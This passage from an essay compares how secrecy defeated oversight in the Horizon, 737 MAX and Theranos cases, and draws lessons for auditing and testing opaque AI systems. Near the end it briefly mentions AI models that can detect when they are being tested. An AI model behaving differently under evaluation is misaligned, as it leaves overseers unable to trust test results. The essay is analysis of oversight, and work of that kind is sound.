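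Pfizer kept its assessment private, so its caution protected only Pfizer. Theranos later sent Walgreens and investors a favourable report on its own technology that carried Pfizer's logo. At her trial, Holmes admitted she had added the logo herself. The company that had looked most closely at the device and walked away therefore appeared to endorse it. Anyone who called Pfizer about the report could have learned that the endorsement was false.

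Official checks had gaps too. The FAA at least had to approve the MAX, but laboratories could sell tests they had developed themselves without the Food and Drug Administration reviewing them first. In 2013 a state inspector saw Theranos's laboratory of conventional machines but not the separate room that held the Edisons. This resembles the audit experiment in which a dishonest developer returned results for a different patient's record. In both cases, even a careful examiner could learn nothing about what needed checking.

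Two young employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, had seen the Edison fail quality checks. Shultz, a grandson of the board member, complained to Holmes in 2014, to no effect. In February 2015 the medical researcher John Ioannidis pointed out in a journal article that Theranos had published almost nothing for other scientists to examine. Carreyrou's first article, based partly on accounts from former employees, appeared that October, and federal inspectors then found problems serious enough to endanger patients. In 2016 Theranos cancelled two years of Edison results. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

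Testing Theranos from outside was quite easy. In July 2015, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York sent 60 healthy volunteers for blood tests at Theranos and two large competitors. Theranos reported results outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the competitors did. The researchers could not tell which machines Theranos had used, but a buyer did not need to know that to worry about the difference.

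### What the three cases have in common

| | Horizon | 737 MAX | Theranos |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was hidden | Known bugs and remote access to accounts | The strength of MCAS and its reliance on one vane | Which machines ran the tests, and how accurately |
| From whom | Sub-postmasters and courts | Pilots, airlines and parts of the FAA | Patients, partners and investors |
| What replaced checking | A legal presumption and the supplier's expert | Approval by Boeing's own employees | A famous board and well-known partners |
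| Who had early doubts | Sub-postmasters | Some Boeing engineers and a test pilot | A Pfizer scientist, a Walgreens consultant and employees |
| What exposed the fault | Records obtained in a lawsuit | Two crashes | Employees, a journalist and inspectors |

Prestige was central only at Theranos. The Post Office relied more on the law and on its power over sub-postmasters, so a rule against trusting famous people would not have helped Misra. The FAA relied more on a system of delegation that it had used for years. In all three cases, though, the organisation with the best information stood to lose money or reputation by sharing it, and the people who raised doubts could not force it to.

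Secrecy caused most of the opacity in these cases. Fujitsu's engineers could trace a false shortfall to a line of code once they looked for it, Boeing's engineers knew how many angle-of-attack vanes MCAS used, and Theranos's staff knew which machines they were running. Horizon was so large that probably nobody understood all of it, but a defendant needed only the records of errors like the one in her accounts.

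AI companies can keep the same kinds of secrets. A developer might withhold a bad test result, a list of known failures or a change made after an audit, as Boeing did when it strengthened MCAS after the FAA had learned about the original version. Disclosing this information is no harder for an AI developer than for an aircraft maker, and an overseer can ask for it without understanding the model's weights.

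However, disclosure would solve less of the problem for a neural network. If Fujitsu had published Horizon's code and error records, an independent engineer could have found out why a branch's accounts were wrong. But even the developers of a large network cannot fully explain its outputs, so no court order or whistleblower could reveal why the network missed a particular patient's sepsis. The three cases give no guidance on this kind of opacity, so they do not prove that opaque AI will fail.

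### The objection that AI can be tested

The strongest objection to the comparison is that people can test an AI model millions of times, whereas outsiders rarely tested these three systems. Sub-postmasters could not experiment with Horizon, and airlines that did not know MCAS existed could not test it with a false reading. Thousands of people test each leading language model within hours of its release.

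This objection works very well against the comparison with Theranos. A company could not sell a language model for years if the model failed at most of its advertised tasks, because customers would notice on the first day. The Mount Sinai study needed 60 volunteers and several days of blood tests to find a warning sign, while an equivalent test of a public AI model might take an hour.

Horizon is a harder case for the objection, because branches used it every day for two decades. But that use tested it very little, since nobody systematically compared its figures with a reliable independent record. When the figures and the cash disagreed, the Post Office tended to blame the sub-postmaster, so computer errors went into the records as thefts. An AI system that flags benefit fraud could have an equally misleading record if officials treated everyone it flagged as guilty and counted the penalties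 as successes.

The MAX shows that the choice of test can matter more than the number of tests. Boeing tested unwanted MCAS activations in a simulator, but American accident investigators found that it had not simulated the vane failure that would cause them. A failed vane also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the real crews faced a much more confusing emergency than the test pilots had. One realistic simulated flight with a failed vane might have revealed this problem, which no number of flights with working vanes would have done.

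Ease of testing is therefore an advantage of AI, but only for people who can choose the tests and find out the right answers. It also helps less with models that can detect when they are being tested. Misra's expert had to ask the prosecution for data about a system he could not run. If an AI fraud detector flagged someone today, her expert could change one entry in her file and see whether the flag disappeared, provided the court made the supplier give him access to the version that had flagged her.
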